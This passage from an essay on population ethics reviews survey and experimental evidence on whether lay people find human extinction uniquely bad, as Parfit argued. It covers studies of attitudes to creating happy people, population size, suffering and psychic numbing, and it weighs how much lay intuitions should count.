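Participants in both general samples also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, and those with higher scores were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

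The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.6 in Britain and 1.2 in the United States. An odds ratio of 1.2 means that each extra point on the test is associated with 1.2 times the odds of choosing the second difference. The British figure is probably a misprint. An odds ratio should equal e raised to the power of the model's coefficient. The American coefficient of 0.21 gives 1.23, which matches the reported figure, but the British coefficient of 0.15 gives 1.16, not 1.6. With an odds ratio of 1.16, one more point on the test would take a person from a 50% chance of choosing the second difference to a 54% chance. With 1.6, it would be 62%. There is therefore a link in both countries, but it is modest, and tiny compared with the effect of the utopia version.

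Schubert and colleagues suggest that deliberation may lead people to find extinction uniquely bad while intuition leads them the other way, though they call for more research. They measured the link between test scores and finding extinction uniquely bad across all five versions together, so other explanations are possible. Two of the versions contain extra text that favours the second difference, and careful readers are more likely to take it in. People who do well on the test may also find it easier to follow a question about the difference between two differences. The case for deliberation would be better if the link were just as strong in the control version alone, which has no extra text. Even then, an experiment that made some people think for longer would be more convincing than a comparison between people who already differ in many ways.

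### People who work on preventing extinction

For the last of these studies, Schubert and colleagues recruited people through social media groups about existential risk and a newsletter for effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their time and money. Of the 196 participants, 83 named reducing existential risk as the most important cause, and 71 of these passed an attention check.

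Nearly all the participants who devote themselves to preventing extinction ranked the outcomes as expected. In their control group, which was not told that the future would be good, 86% judged the second difference to be greater, compared with 23% of the British public. The large gap between these participants and the public supports the question as a measure.

Schubert and colleagues think that finding extinction uniquely bad may be an important motive for taking up this work. But joining these groups could also lead people to that view, since many members will have met Parfit's argument after joining. Some may also have recognised the question. Their answers could also reflect different expectations more than different values. If they already assumed that humanity would recover and have a long and happy future, they would have understood the control version roughly as everyone else understood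 the utopia version.

The rise from 86% to 95% in the utopia version was not statistically significant, but this is no evidence that the quality of the future doesn't matter to these participants. Only four people in the control group and two in the utopia group chose the first difference, so the study had little chance of detecting an effect. A version in which humanity's long future was mediocre or miserable would have been a much better test, because the percentage had far more room to fall than to rise.

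### Later evidence

Schubert and colleagues report that five supplementary studies supported these findings. No other team seems to have published a direct replication. In the talk, Schubert recalled informal studies by someone else, in which people received a much fuller account of the argument for caring about the long-term future, including its ethical premises. Schubert remembered a fairly strong effect, which is consistent with the result of the salience version. But because people received both facts and moral arguments, these studies can't show how much each contributed to the effect.

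The closest later work is by Coleman and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2024, they surveyed American and Chinese people about extinction but didn't ask anyone to compare it with near-extinction. They suggest that future research compare preventing extinction with preventing lesser catastrophes. The evidence on Parfit's question is also narrow, since everyone in the two general samples who answered it lived in Britain or the United States, whereas Coleman and colleagues also surveyed people in China.

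## Do lay people reason from the value of the future?

Someone who reads about a utopia could choose the second difference without holding Parfit's premises, perhaps because losing all human knowledge forever sounds so final. The premises are easier to check separately, and researchers have asked lay people how good they expect the future to be, whether it is good to create happy people, and whether a large happy population is better than a small one. They have also asked how much society should do to prevent extinction, and accepting Parfit's argument ought to affect people's answers.

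### How good a future do people expect?

In their first study, Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans how good the future would be if humanity did not go extinct, on a scale from 1 (much worse than the present) through 4 (about as good) to 7 (much better). The average answer was 4.48, so most people don't seem to expect a utopia, though the answers varied a great deal.

People who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse. The correlation was 0.51, which is high for two single survey questions and means that one answer accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. We would expect this if people judge extinction by how good the future it would prevent would be.

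But a correlation can't show that this is how they reason. Someone who is fond of humanity may both expect people to do well and hate the thought of their disappearing. The influence may also run the other way, if people who find extinction horrifying prefer to believe that the future is worth saving.

Optimism could also influence both answers, and more optimistic people did judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.32. That correlation is too weak for optimism to explain the whole link between the answers. To do so, optimism's correlations with the two answers would have to multiply to 0.51, so its correlation with the expected quality of the future would have to be about 1.6, and no correlation can be higher than 1. However, Schubert and colleagues measured optimism with a single question, and a better measure might explain more.

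Even if expectations do affect how bad extinction seems, people may not be thinking about later generations. A better future also benefits people already alive who live to see its first few decades, so someone who cares only about people already alive would think extinction worse if the years ahead looked good. The utopia condition is better evidence on whether people are thinking about later generations, because most people alive in that scenario die before the good future arrives. However, that condition changed more than the quality of the future.

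### Is it good to create happy people?

In the same questionnaire, Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not better") to 7 ("definitely better"), the average answer was 4.45. Someone who holds the neutrality intuition should answer 1, so an average near the middle is not clear support for it. We would expect such an average if many people were unsure, or if some accepted the idea that a happy person improves the world and others rejected it. People who accepted it were slightly more likely to find extinction bad (the correlation was 0.22). People's views of extinction were much more closely related to how good they expected the future to be than to what they thought about creating people.

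The most detailed evidence comes from Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, who ran nine experiments with American participants. The abstract gives a total of 5,776 participants, but the numbers recruited for each experiment add up to 4,776. The researchers analysed the answers of 4,191.

In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of a million inhabitants whose lives were neither happy nor unhappy. They rated how much better or worse the world would be with one more person in it, where 4 meant equally good. Adding someone with the greatest happiness imaginable scored 5.06, and adding someone with the worst suffering imaginable scored 3.08. On average, people thought the happy life improved the world about as much as the miserable life worsened it. This contradicts the procreation asymmetry, which the researchers had expected to find at least in a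 weak form.

A second experiment, with 369 participants, gave similar results when each participant judged only one kind of life. It also varied how many people the world already held. Participants rated the addition of a happy person at 5.64 in an empty world, but only 4.74 in a world that already held 10 billion neutral people. On the total view, the happy person should improve both worlds equally, while on the average view, they greatly improve the empty world and make almost no difference to the populated one. The answers fall between the two views.

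A neutral person in an empty world scored only 4.25, so people mostly valued the new person's happiness rather than having somebody in the world. A higher score would have fit the idea that humanity's existence is valuable in itself.

In *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, the economist Dean Spears (2019) described a happy couple with two children who are deciding whether to have another. Participants read several facts the couple might learn about the child, such as that the child would be good at sports, and said whether each counted morally for having the child, counted against it or was irrelevant. In two studies with 418 people in all, about 74% said both a very happy life and a very unhappy one would matter. Only 12.5% in one study and 15.1% in the other gave answers that fit the asymmetry, the view that the unhappy life matters but the happy one doesn't.

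People who judged the unhappy life first were more likely to say that both lives mattered (80%, compared with 68% of those who judged the happy life first). The order mainly affected people who did badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test. Spears takes this as a sign that the asymmetry appeals to some people at first but loses its appeal when they think harder.

In another study, each person judged only one life, whose quality was set at random from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). The better the life, the more people counted it in favour of having the child. But Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears’s ‘The Asymmetry of Population Ethics’*, points out that no more than about 47% did so even for the best possible life. That figure is rough, because only a few dozen people judged that life, but it is well below the three quarters in the earlier studies. People may be more willing to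 count happiness in favour of having a child when they have just counted misery against it, or can see that they are about to.

Aaron also doubts that the couple's case isolates the right question. A happy child would bring joy to the family. The couple might also have been worried that a third child would be ill, and the news that the child will be happy removes that worry. Or the child's happiness could weaken the reasons against having the child without being a reason in favour. Participants could choose only "for", "against" or "irrelevant", so those who had any of these thoughts would probably have chosen "for". Spears had tested the effect on the family by telling half of one group that everyone else would be just as well off either way. This made no difference, but it doesn't address the other two possibilities.

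In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) responds by asking whether the asymmetry can really be an intuition if finding it takes so much philosophical care. Spears adds that it doesn't much matter whether a quarter, a half or three quarters of people share it, because support is partial in every case. That is a fair reply to philosophers who defend the asymmetry as common sense. It is less helpful for finding out how many people agree with Parfit, because the difference between a quarter and three quarters matters a lot for that question.

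The experiments by Caviola and colleagues avoid many of Aaron's objections, since they involve no parents with worries or duties. But their results are averages, which could be above the midpoint even if a large minority saw no value in the new life. So many people probably reject strict neutrality, and perhaps most do, though they may be only weakly committed to creating happy people.

### How much does suffering count?

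Three of the experiments by Caviola and colleagues measured how much happiness people think it takes to make up for suffering. In one, participants imagined a world of 1,000 inhabitants. Some always felt as if they were falling in love, and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one.

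Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so in a later experiment the researchers described mild happiness and mild suffering and stated that they were equally strong: an hour of each would cancel out for the person experiencing them. The average share of happy people required fell to 62%, or about 1.6 happy people for each unhappy one. The most common answer was 51%, and more than a third of people answered 50% or 51%. Many people therefore weigh the two equally, while others give suffering considerably more weight.

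In the remaining experiment, some people judged a world that mixed extreme happiness with mild unhappiness, using a scale from −100 to +100. If extreme happiness is +100 and mild unhappiness is −10, a world in which a tenth of people are happy has more happiness than suffering. On average, people asked for 62% to be happy. It is hard to explain this as a weighing of amounts, because people would have to give suffering many times the weight of happiness, far more than in the same experiment when the two were equally intense. It seems more likely that many people wanted a comfortable majority to be happy.

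The wording could produce such a preference. Reinstein summarises two evaluations of the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. One evaluator, Stijn Bruers, suggests asking instead what percentage of unhappy people would make the world bad overall. If people also required a clear majority to be unhappy before calling the world bad, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and reserving judgement about worlds in between.

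These ratios matter for the quality premise only when combined with a forecast. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates how people weigh good against bad from how much of each they expect. If the future resembles the present, and 84% of people say they are happy, it meets even the stricter threshold of 76%. So the extra weight people give to suffering doesn't stop them from thinking the future is worth having. However, the comparison leaves out animals and assumes that people weigh being fairly happy against being fairly unhappy in the same way as they weigh the extremes.

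People become much stricter when they have to act. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, the same researchers asked 172 people in a pilot study when they would press a button to create a new world. They wanted about 100 happy people for each unhappy one. Few realistic futures would meet that standard, but it is a standard for deciding whether to create a world, while Parfit's claim is about how good a world is. People might also be more willing to let humanity continue than to create a new world.

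The center also cites the *Superintelligence survey* of 14,866 people by the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of powerful technology. It asked what a future civilization should strive for, and about a third of people ranked minimizing suffering first, more than chose any other aim. But respondents chose to take the survey on the institute's website, where it accompanied a book about advanced AI, so they may be very unlike the public. People who want a future civilization to reduce suffering can also want that civilization to exist, and many of them would be satisfied with the utopia in the experiment by Schubert and colleagues, where suffering is massively reduced.

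### Does a larger happy population count for more?

Parfit's argument requires that an extra happy life is good and that the value of such lives adds up, so that losing trillions of them is far worse than losing a few. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people think this way by asking 789 people to choose between civilizations that would last for millions of years and differed only in size. The larger one always had ten times as many people alive at once. Participants read that there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation.

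The table gives the average answers, where 7 is a strong preference for the larger civilization, 4 is no preference and 1 is a strong preference for the smaller one.

| Everyone's life is | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred a civilization of 10,000 happy people to one of 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. The median ideal size they named was 1.5 million. On the total view, a happy civilization ten times as large is ten times as good, so participants who held that view should have preferred the larger one in every case.

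Some participants' comments showed that they still worried about crowding, even though the researchers had ruled it out and dropped people who didn't accept this. The median ideal size for the unhappy civilization was 100 rather than zero, which might mean that some people want humanity to exist even if everyone in it is miserable.

The Center for Reducing Suffering infers from these results that people think it more important to prevent a huge miserable population than to create a huge happy one, and suspects that the gap would grow with astronomical numbers. The results do show a gap, but the row for neutral lives casts doubt on the idea that it would grow. People also liked large populations less when the lives were neutral, so much of their growing resistance to large unhappy populations may be resistance to large populations of any kind. Compared with neutral lives, unhappiness lowers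 the score by 1.61 points at the smallest population size but only 1.16 at the largest, and happiness raises it by 0.47 at the smallest but only 0.23 at the largest.

*Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) found that many people, though not all, could prefer a larger population with good lives if average wellbeing fell little or not at all. Caviola and colleagues report that only 35% of participants in that study thought many more than 10 billion people with good lives would be better than 10 billion, rising to 46% when the lives were excellent. So fewer than half clearly preferred the larger population, even when adding people involved no loss.

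People cared more about how happy a population was than about how large it was. In another of the nine experiments, 213 people compared 1,000 people at a happiness of 100, the highest possible, with various larger populations. They preferred 100,000 people at 90 to the 1,000. But they preferred the 1,000 to 100,000 people at 50, and even to a billion people at 50, although the billion have 500,000 times as much happiness in total. People told to think carefully still leaned towards the 1,000, though less strongly.

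For these participants, losing a small utopia could be worse than losing an enormous future of fairly happy lives, which would help explain why a utopian future so strongly affects how people see extinction. But the scale may have misled some of them. Of the 622 people recruited for the whole experiment, 159 failed to identify 0 as neither good nor bad when asked afterwards, and 96 of these thought it meant extremely unhappy. To those 96, a life at 50 would look neutral or worse. The researchers excluded these people and got the same pattern with or without them, but others may still have thought of 50 as a middling score.

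The preference for a high average can lead to strange results. In the last experiment, participants compared a population of 1,000 people in the worst suffering imaginable, at −100, with one containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at −90. They tended to think the second was better, though the only difference was the extra thousand people in terrible pain. When the researchers asked directly whether adding less unhappy people to a miserable world was good or bad, the average answer leaned toward bad. About a third of these participants contradicted themselves by calling it bad after preferring the populations that included such people.

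Bruers expects people's views on neutrality and the asymmetry to depend heavily on which alternatives they are shown, and is only weakly confident that people reject both. The contradiction in the last experiment supports this caution. The Unjournal's other evaluator, who is anonymous, questions whether the answers are moral intuitions at all. In one experiment, people chose between 4,000 people at a happiness of 60 and 6,000 at 40. Fewer than half could say that the totals were equal. Those who got it right also preferred the smaller, happier population, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the preference. But if most people don't naturally work out a total, they probably don't work out how much happiness extinction destroys either.

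### Why do people want to prevent extinction?

Coleman and colleagues ran five studies, four in the United States and one in China, with 2,147 people. Roughly two thirds of the people they asked called extinction bad. When Americans rated possible reasons why it would be bad, the strongest were that it would destroy all human progress, that it would break our duty to protect future generations, and that it would be painful for those who died.

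Only the last of these concerns the process of dying out. The loss of progress resembles the idea of unfinished achievements. The duty to future generations comes closer to Parfit's concern, but protecting later people from harm is different from ensuring they exist. None of the top three reasons is simply that trillions of people would miss out on happiness.

Most participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering. They thought a painful extinction would be worse than a painless one, but on average they considered both bad, so pain was only part of what they objected to.

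Participants also thought extinction this century fairly likely, with a median estimate of 5% in both American surveys that asked and 15% in the Chinese one, though the gap between the countries could be due to chance. The median American said the risk would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%. In both countries, most people set this threshold above their own estimate of the risk.

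These thresholds are surprisingly high even for someone who ignores the future. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 30% chance amounts to 2.4 billion. People who count only the living could therefore have strong reasons to act at much lower odds, so neglect of future generations can't fully explain why the thresholds are so high.

People may doubt that society can do much to reduce the risk. In one study, 92% agreed that some actions would reduce it at least slightly, and in another, two thirds leaned towards thinking that society could reduce it meaningfully. But Coleman and colleagues didn't ask how large they thought the reduction would be. Someone who thinks that a great deal of money would reduce a 5% risk only to 4.99% might sensibly spend it on hospitals instead.

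The answers also depend on how researchers ask. When people considered extinction alone, 63% of an American sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. But 71% of the same sample set the level of risk that would justify this priority above their own estimate of the actual risk, which implies that it shouldn't be the highest priority. At least a third must have given both answers. When another American sample ranked eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

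### Can larger stakes change people's priorities?

Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of getting people to take the size of the loss into account. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered the risk of everyone in a city of a million dying. They said how likely this would have to be to become the highest priority, then answered the same question about human extinction. The other half answered only the extinction question. Since extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people, the researchers expected the comparison to lower the threshold for extinction.

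The median did fall, from 20% to 9.5%, so people were readier to say that a given risk would justify top priority. But when they then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and five current problems, such as health care and education, the two groups gave almost the same answers. On a scale from −3 (strongly favouring the current problem) to +3 (strongly favouring preventing extinction), they averaged 0.54 without the city and 0.64 with it, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

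The other experiment, with 568 Americans, tested whether people didn't know how to combine probability with stakes. Half took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. One example was a volcano that was unlikely to erupt but would kill thousands if nobody prepared. After the lesson, 85% solved at least two of three practice problems, and the researchers told them to use the method in their remaining answers. Their priorities were nearly the same as those of people without the lesson (−0.69 compared with −0.68), and both groups had thresholds of about 20%.

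The lesson did lower their estimates of the risk, from a median of 12% to 5%. This makes the result harder to interpret, because people may also have started to give more weight to how much was at stake, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and depend little on their beliefs about probability and harm, but the control groups of the two experiments give a reason to doubt this. They averaged 0.54 and −0.68 on what appears to be the same scale, only two months apart, so one group leaned towards preventing extinction and the other towards current problems. The experiments used different groups of people, and the wording and order of the questions also differed. But the gap of 1.2 points is far larger than any change either experiment produced on purpose, which suggests that context can shift people's priorities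 even if teaching them the arithmetic doesn't.

Neither experiment gives participants any information about the future that extinction would destroy. The city draws attention to the number of people who would die, and the lesson teaches people to multiply. A participant who multiplied correctly could still count only the 8 billion people alive today. To test whether the value of the future affects priorities, researchers would have to describe that future, as Schubert and colleagues did in the utopia condition, and then ask people to divide the money.

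### What do people's own answers imply?

People seem to expect humanity to last long enough for the weak form of Parfit's claim to hold. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which a slight majority didn't think humanity would go extinct, and most of the others thought extinction was at least 500 years away. The more recent estimates also support this. If the risk of extinction stayed at 5% per century, Thorstad's formula would give humanity an expected future of 19 centuries, or nearly six if it stayed at 15%.

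On the total view, if future lives are about as good as today's, the second difference is greater after an 80% catastrophe as long as the survivors are slightly more likely than not to recover. The chance needed is 51% with 19 centuries ahead and 52% with nearly six. Yet about four in five lay people in the control condition chose the first difference. These averages come from different samples, so they can't show that any particular person was inconsistent. But the typical answers are inconsistent unless people doubt that the survivors would recover or don't add up future lives as the total view does.

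None of these surveys asked about recovery, but there is good evidence that people don't add up lives in this way. They think a happy life makes the world better, but they see little or no gain in having ten billion happy people instead of one billion, and they would accept a far smaller total of happiness for a higher average. So they can agree that the future would be good, and that it is good for happy people to exist, without concluding that losing the future is millions of times worse than losing most people alive today. Someone who reasons this way might still find extinction uniquely bad in the weak sense, especially if the future would be wonderful, but has no obvious reason to find it uniquely bad in the strong sense.

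The evidence has a large gap because no one in these studies had to say how much better a longer future would be. Parfit's argument was mainly about time, but Caviola and colleagues varied how many people are alive at once, not how long humanity lasts. On the total view, the two are equivalent, but lay people may value them differently. A person could think that one billion people are enough for any civilization and still believe that a million years of history would be far better than a thousand.

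## How much should lay intuitions count?

Most people who answer Parfit's question without a prompt don't find extinction uniquely bad. They may be making an error by overlooking the long term and responding too weakly to large numbers. Or they may hold a moral view on which harm to actual victims matters more than lives that never begin. Their judgment might be evidence against Parfit if it reflects a widespread moral view, but not if it is an error.

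Schubert and colleagues lean towards the first reading. The Unjournal came closer to the second when it considered whether to commission a review of their study. It took the unprompted answers as a sign that people's gut attitudes don't fit the total view and don't show any special aversion to extinction.

### Telling the two readings apart

People are likely to correct an error once they notice it, but to keep a moral view after thinking it through. The best test would ask the same people twice, give them a full and fair account of both sides in between, and have them explain their answers. Someone who says they forgot about the future made an error, but someone who says they considered it and cared more about the people who would die is expressing a moral view. Researchers would also have to ask how likely people thought recovery was, so as not to mistake doubts about it for an error or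 a moral view.

The salience version comes closest to such a test. Its reminder of the long term changed many answers, but about half or more of the participants in each country still chose the first difference. Neglect may explain some of those answers too, since reading a few sentences is a weak substitute for careful thought.

The utopia version changed more people's answers, but people can change an answer because they learned new facts, without having made an error. Suppose someone gives a life that never begins a tenth of the weight of a death, and expects the survivors of an 80% catastrophe to recover. Without changing their moral view, they should choose the first difference if they expect fewer than 48 billion more people to live, and the second if they read about a much longer future. The Unjournal also wondered whether the utopia version was "a bit like leading the witness", and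 thought it might show only that people aren't extremely resistant to Parfit's argument.

Few people's answers fit a strict version of the moral view, on which the lives of people who are never born don't count at all. Caviola and colleagues found that people on average think adding a happy person improves the world. If a moral view explains the unprompted answers, it is probably a moderate one that gives victims extra weight. Coleman and colleagues found that participants put current problems ahead of preventing extinction. This could be because people favour those who already exist, but the researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine this rigorously.

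The link between cognitive reflection and finding extinction uniquely bad is only a correlation, so it doesn't settle the matter. Reflective people also tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, so they may differ in their values as well as in how many mistakes they make. Schubert and colleagues gave their participants the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which partly measures how much someone values overall welfare regardless of who receives it. Comparing people with equal scores on that scale would help show how far the link is due to values rather than to fewer mistakes.

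More reflection does not always lead people to give more weight to consequences. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports on a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences. The study's dilemmas were about what to do, whereas Parfit asks which outcome is worse, so the result may not apply to his question. It is still a reason not to assume that everyone would agree with Parfit after enough reflection.

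People who work to reduce existential risk have thought about extinction for longer than most. But many of them may have chosen that work because Parfit's argument already appealed to them, so their agreement confirms the argument no more than vegetarians' agreement confirms the case against meat.

The existing evidence best fits a mixture of explanations. Neglect explains a substantial minority of the unprompted answers. Many of the others could come from giving moderate priority to victims, from doubts about recovery, or from a weak response to large numbers.

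### Do people respond too weakly to large numbers?

The biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi said he would risk his life for one suffering man but could not multiply that man's suffering by a hundred million. Slovic (2007), in *If I look at the mass I will never act*, uses the remark to introduce research on psychic numbing, in which each further death adds less to how bad a disaster feels as the death toll rises.

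In the best-known experiment, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, 1996) asked 165 students to imagine running a charitable foundation. Three medical institutes each wanted $10 million for a new treatment, and the students had to say how many lives each treatment must save in a year to deserve the money. The diseases being treated had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people the year before.

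If every life has equal value, the number of lives a treatment must save to deserve funding shouldn't depend on how many other people have the disease. But 65% of the students set a higher number when the disease killed more people. Their median answers were 9,000 for the smallest disease, 60,000 for the middle one and 100,000 for the largest, so they would have turned down a treatment that saved 50,000 people from the largest disease while funding one that saved 9,000 from the smallest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three diseases, with a median of only 100.

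The effect was much weaker when the students could compare the treatments side by side. They ranked three treatments, which would save 10,000 of 15,000 people, 15,000 of 160,000 and 20,000 of 290,000. Only about 16% ranked them by the proportion saved, and at least half ranked them by the number saved.

Later attempts to repeat this research have had mixed results. In two other experiments, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues found that people preferred saving a given number of refugees in a small camp to saving as many in a large one. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated these experiments with 4,799 people in five rounds. Two rounds found numbing, but the three that repeated the first experiment found the opposite, a preference for saving a smaller proportion. None of the five rounds repeated the experiment with the medical grants.

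Research on compassion fade suggests that feeling can weaken with as few as two victims. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked Swedish students how much they would give to help either one hungry child or two. The average was 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for two. With real money the gap was smaller, at 24.5 and 21.5 kronor. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports finding no difference between appeals for one victim and for many. Even if the effect is real, it can't easily explain a comparison in which both catastrophes have billions of nameless victims. It might help explain why people who don't yet exist, and have no faces or names, arouse so little feeling.

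### Does numbing explain the answers about extinction?

Schubert and colleagues described the catastrophes as percentages and showed all three outcomes side by side. Numbing was weak when people compared treatments side by side, so it may be weak here too. More importantly, people could choose the first difference without being numb, since it involves four times as many deaths as the second.

A rough calculation shows what numbing could add. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite a study in which the perceived size of a war was proportional to its death toll raised to the power of 0.32. At that rate, a war with nine times as many deaths seems only about twice as large. (They say three times, but that would require a power of 0.5.) The table applies the same power to the 80% catastrophe, counting only deaths, and gives each difference as a share of the gap between no catastrophe and extinction.

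| How people respond to the numbers | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 80% | 20% |
| Numbed, counting the dead | 93% | 7% |
| Numbed, counting the survivors | 40% | 60% |

The last row starts from a world in which everyone has died. The first survivors then make the greatest impression, so going from no survivors to 20% feels like a larger change than going from 20% to everyone. Numbing can therefore push people towards either answer, depending on whether they count the dead or the survivors. The question described how many people a catastrophe kills, which encourages people to count the dead. Researchers could test this explanation by describing the same outcomes as everyone, 20% of people or nobody surviving. If numbing has a large effect, far more people should then choose the second difference.

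Numbing could also make people underrate the lives that extinction would prevent. Suppose someone adds these lives to the deaths, counts them all equally and expects humanity to recover fully from near-extinction. Without numbing, the second difference is greater if extinction would prevent more than 4.8 billion future lives. With numbing at a power of 0.32, this threshold rises to about 48 billion. Many participants seem to expect a much larger future. The median American estimate of the risk implies another 19 centuries, which would hold about 190 billion more lives at today's population. So numbing alone probably doesn't explain why most people choose the first difference. They must also be ignoring the prevented lives, giving them less weight or doubting that humanity would recover.

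That figure of 48 billion also fits a person who isn't numb at all but gives each missing life a tenth of the weight of a death. At that figure, an error about numbers and a moral view about victims lead to the same answer, so asking people which difference is greater can't separate them. Changing the wording might, because a considered priority for victims shouldn't disappear as easily as numbing can. In the study of wars, numbing almost disappeared when researchers gave the tolls as deaths per day instead of per war, with the power rising to 0.99.

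Calling any of these responses an error also requires a standard for the right response. Slovic's main standard is that every life has equal value. If we count only the deaths, this supports judging the first difference to be greater. But he also describes a standard on which large losses are disproportionately bad because they threaten a whole community's survival. That could make extinction uniquely bad without counting anyone's future happiness, although the badness would have to rise slightly faster than the cube of the death toll.

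### Evidence, bias or a limit on policy

Some philosophers treat public intuitions as evidence about what is right. *Zika, contraception and the non‐identity problem* suggests that philosophers who reach a conclusion very different from the public's may need to re-examine their reasoning. The suggestion draws on John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing care for newborn babies, accepts that survey results can contribute to this process but can't establish a moral conclusion by themselves.

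On this approach, the surveys bear on only part of Parfit's argument. Whether survivors would rebuild, and how long humanity would last, are questions of fact on which the public has no special insight. Public intuitions are more relevant to whether it is a loss when happy people never exist. Even there, the size of the majority matters less than it seems. If thousands of people give the same answer because they all forgot about the future, their answers together are hardly better evidence than one person's.

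An alternative is to explain the intuitions away. In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether a clash between utilitarianism and our intuitions is a problem for the theory or for the intuitions. Caviola and colleagues suggest looking for intuitions that come from unreliable or biased thinking and giving them less weight. They also consider accepting that we are conflicted, and therefore uncertain which moral theory is right.

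Explaining an intuition away requires showing that it comes from a way of thinking that would mislead people whichever moral view was true. Showing that it conflicts with the total view isn't enough. Numbing meets this standard when the same war seems smaller because of how someone reports the toll. Forgetting the future meets it for anyone who would give the future weight once reminded of it. But strong feelings for victims are a bias only if victims don't deserve extra weight, which is the point in dispute.

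Caviola himself has warned against simply accepting lay people's reactions to dilemmas in population ethics, or basing policy on them. He points out that most people have never thought about these questions, that their answers are often inconsistent and depend on the framing, and that they tend to revise them after more careful reasoning. If the control group's answers deserve little weight because people gave them quickly to an unfamiliar question, then so do the answers Parfit's followers like, from people who found extinction uniquely bad after reading about a utopia.

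A third use of the surveys is to find out what policies people could accept. Coleman and colleagues note that when experts and the public disagree, the public may not understand or accept what experts propose. On this question there may be less conflict than Parfit's comparison suggests, because people can support far more prevention without thinking extinction uniquely bad. In one of the team's studies, the median American thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction and should spend 11%.

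Public acceptance is harder to assume when the argument demands more of people. Schubert and colleagues write that if extinction is uniquely bad, we should be prepared to make substantial sacrifices to realise humanity's potential. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, the critics Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would share Bostrom's ideal of the future. They also fear that such high stakes could be used to justify pre-emptive war or authoritarian government. The utopia in the experiment avoids disagreement over ideals because almost everyone wants less war and less sadness. A real plan for the distant future would have to be much more specific, and agreement could quickly disappear. Public opposition can make it wrong to impose a policy, but it doesn't make the outcome the policy would prevent any less bad.

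### Do philosophers' intuitions pass the same test?

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him, so surveys confirming that they do don't by themselves refute him. He relied on an argument, but its premises concern the value of future lives, and philosophers often defend or reject those premises by appealing to intuition.

Philosophers' intuitions are open to many of the same doubts. Experiments by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, among others, have found that trained philosophers show many of the biases that affect other people's moral judgements. Philosophers can't picture 10^16 lives either. Readers of *Reasons and Persons* also read Parfit's question alongside his remarks about a billion years of possible history, so they are closer to the salience group than to the control group.

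People respond weakly to large numbers, and this numbing can count against others besides Parfit's opponents. The total view reaches its conclusion by multiplying, so it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to feel the size of the loss. The intuition against the repugnant conclusion may come from numbing, because we can vividly imagine a life of muzak and potatoes but not how many such lives there would be. If so, numbing weakens one of the main objections to the total view. Yet people also prefer a smaller, happier population when both number only a few thousand, so numbing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

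Philosophers who write about population are also a self-selected group. Knutsson (2024) argues that the field attracts people who think enormous amounts of welfare are at stake, and that students and authors have to please examiners, reviewers and editors who may share certain intuitions. He also says he was encouraged to follow communication guidelines, endorsed by several organisations, that discouraged writing about the idea that the future will probably be bad. If many philosophers agree with Parfit, this could partly reflect who enters the field and whose work gets published. Knutsson's own intuitions need the same scrutiny, since he believes the best possible population is zero and has a stake in explaining why so few specialists agree.

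Specialists have disagreed from the start, so a non-specialist can't simply defer to them. Knutsson points out that Narveson wrote in 1967 that the existence of a human race as such had no moral point, and that Hermann Vetter denied in 1971 that the existence of mankind was a value in itself.

Philosophers also appeal to popular opinion when it supports their views. Frick wrote that leading to antinatalism would be a serious problem for an idea in population ethics, since most people find antinatalism implausible. Knutsson replies that this is barely an argument. Either position is defensible, but whoever holds it should apply it consistently. If popular disbelief counts against Benatar's antinatalism, it should also carry some weight against Parfit's view of extinction.

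Philosophers have an advantage over lay people because they have tested their intuitions against more cases. Someone who has worked through Broome's three outcomes knows what neutrality about happy lives commits them to, and few survey participants do. This is a good reason to trust philosophers more about which views fit together, but a much weaker reason to trust them more about which intuition to give up when views conflict. Parfit, Broome and Roberts have made different choices about which to give up.
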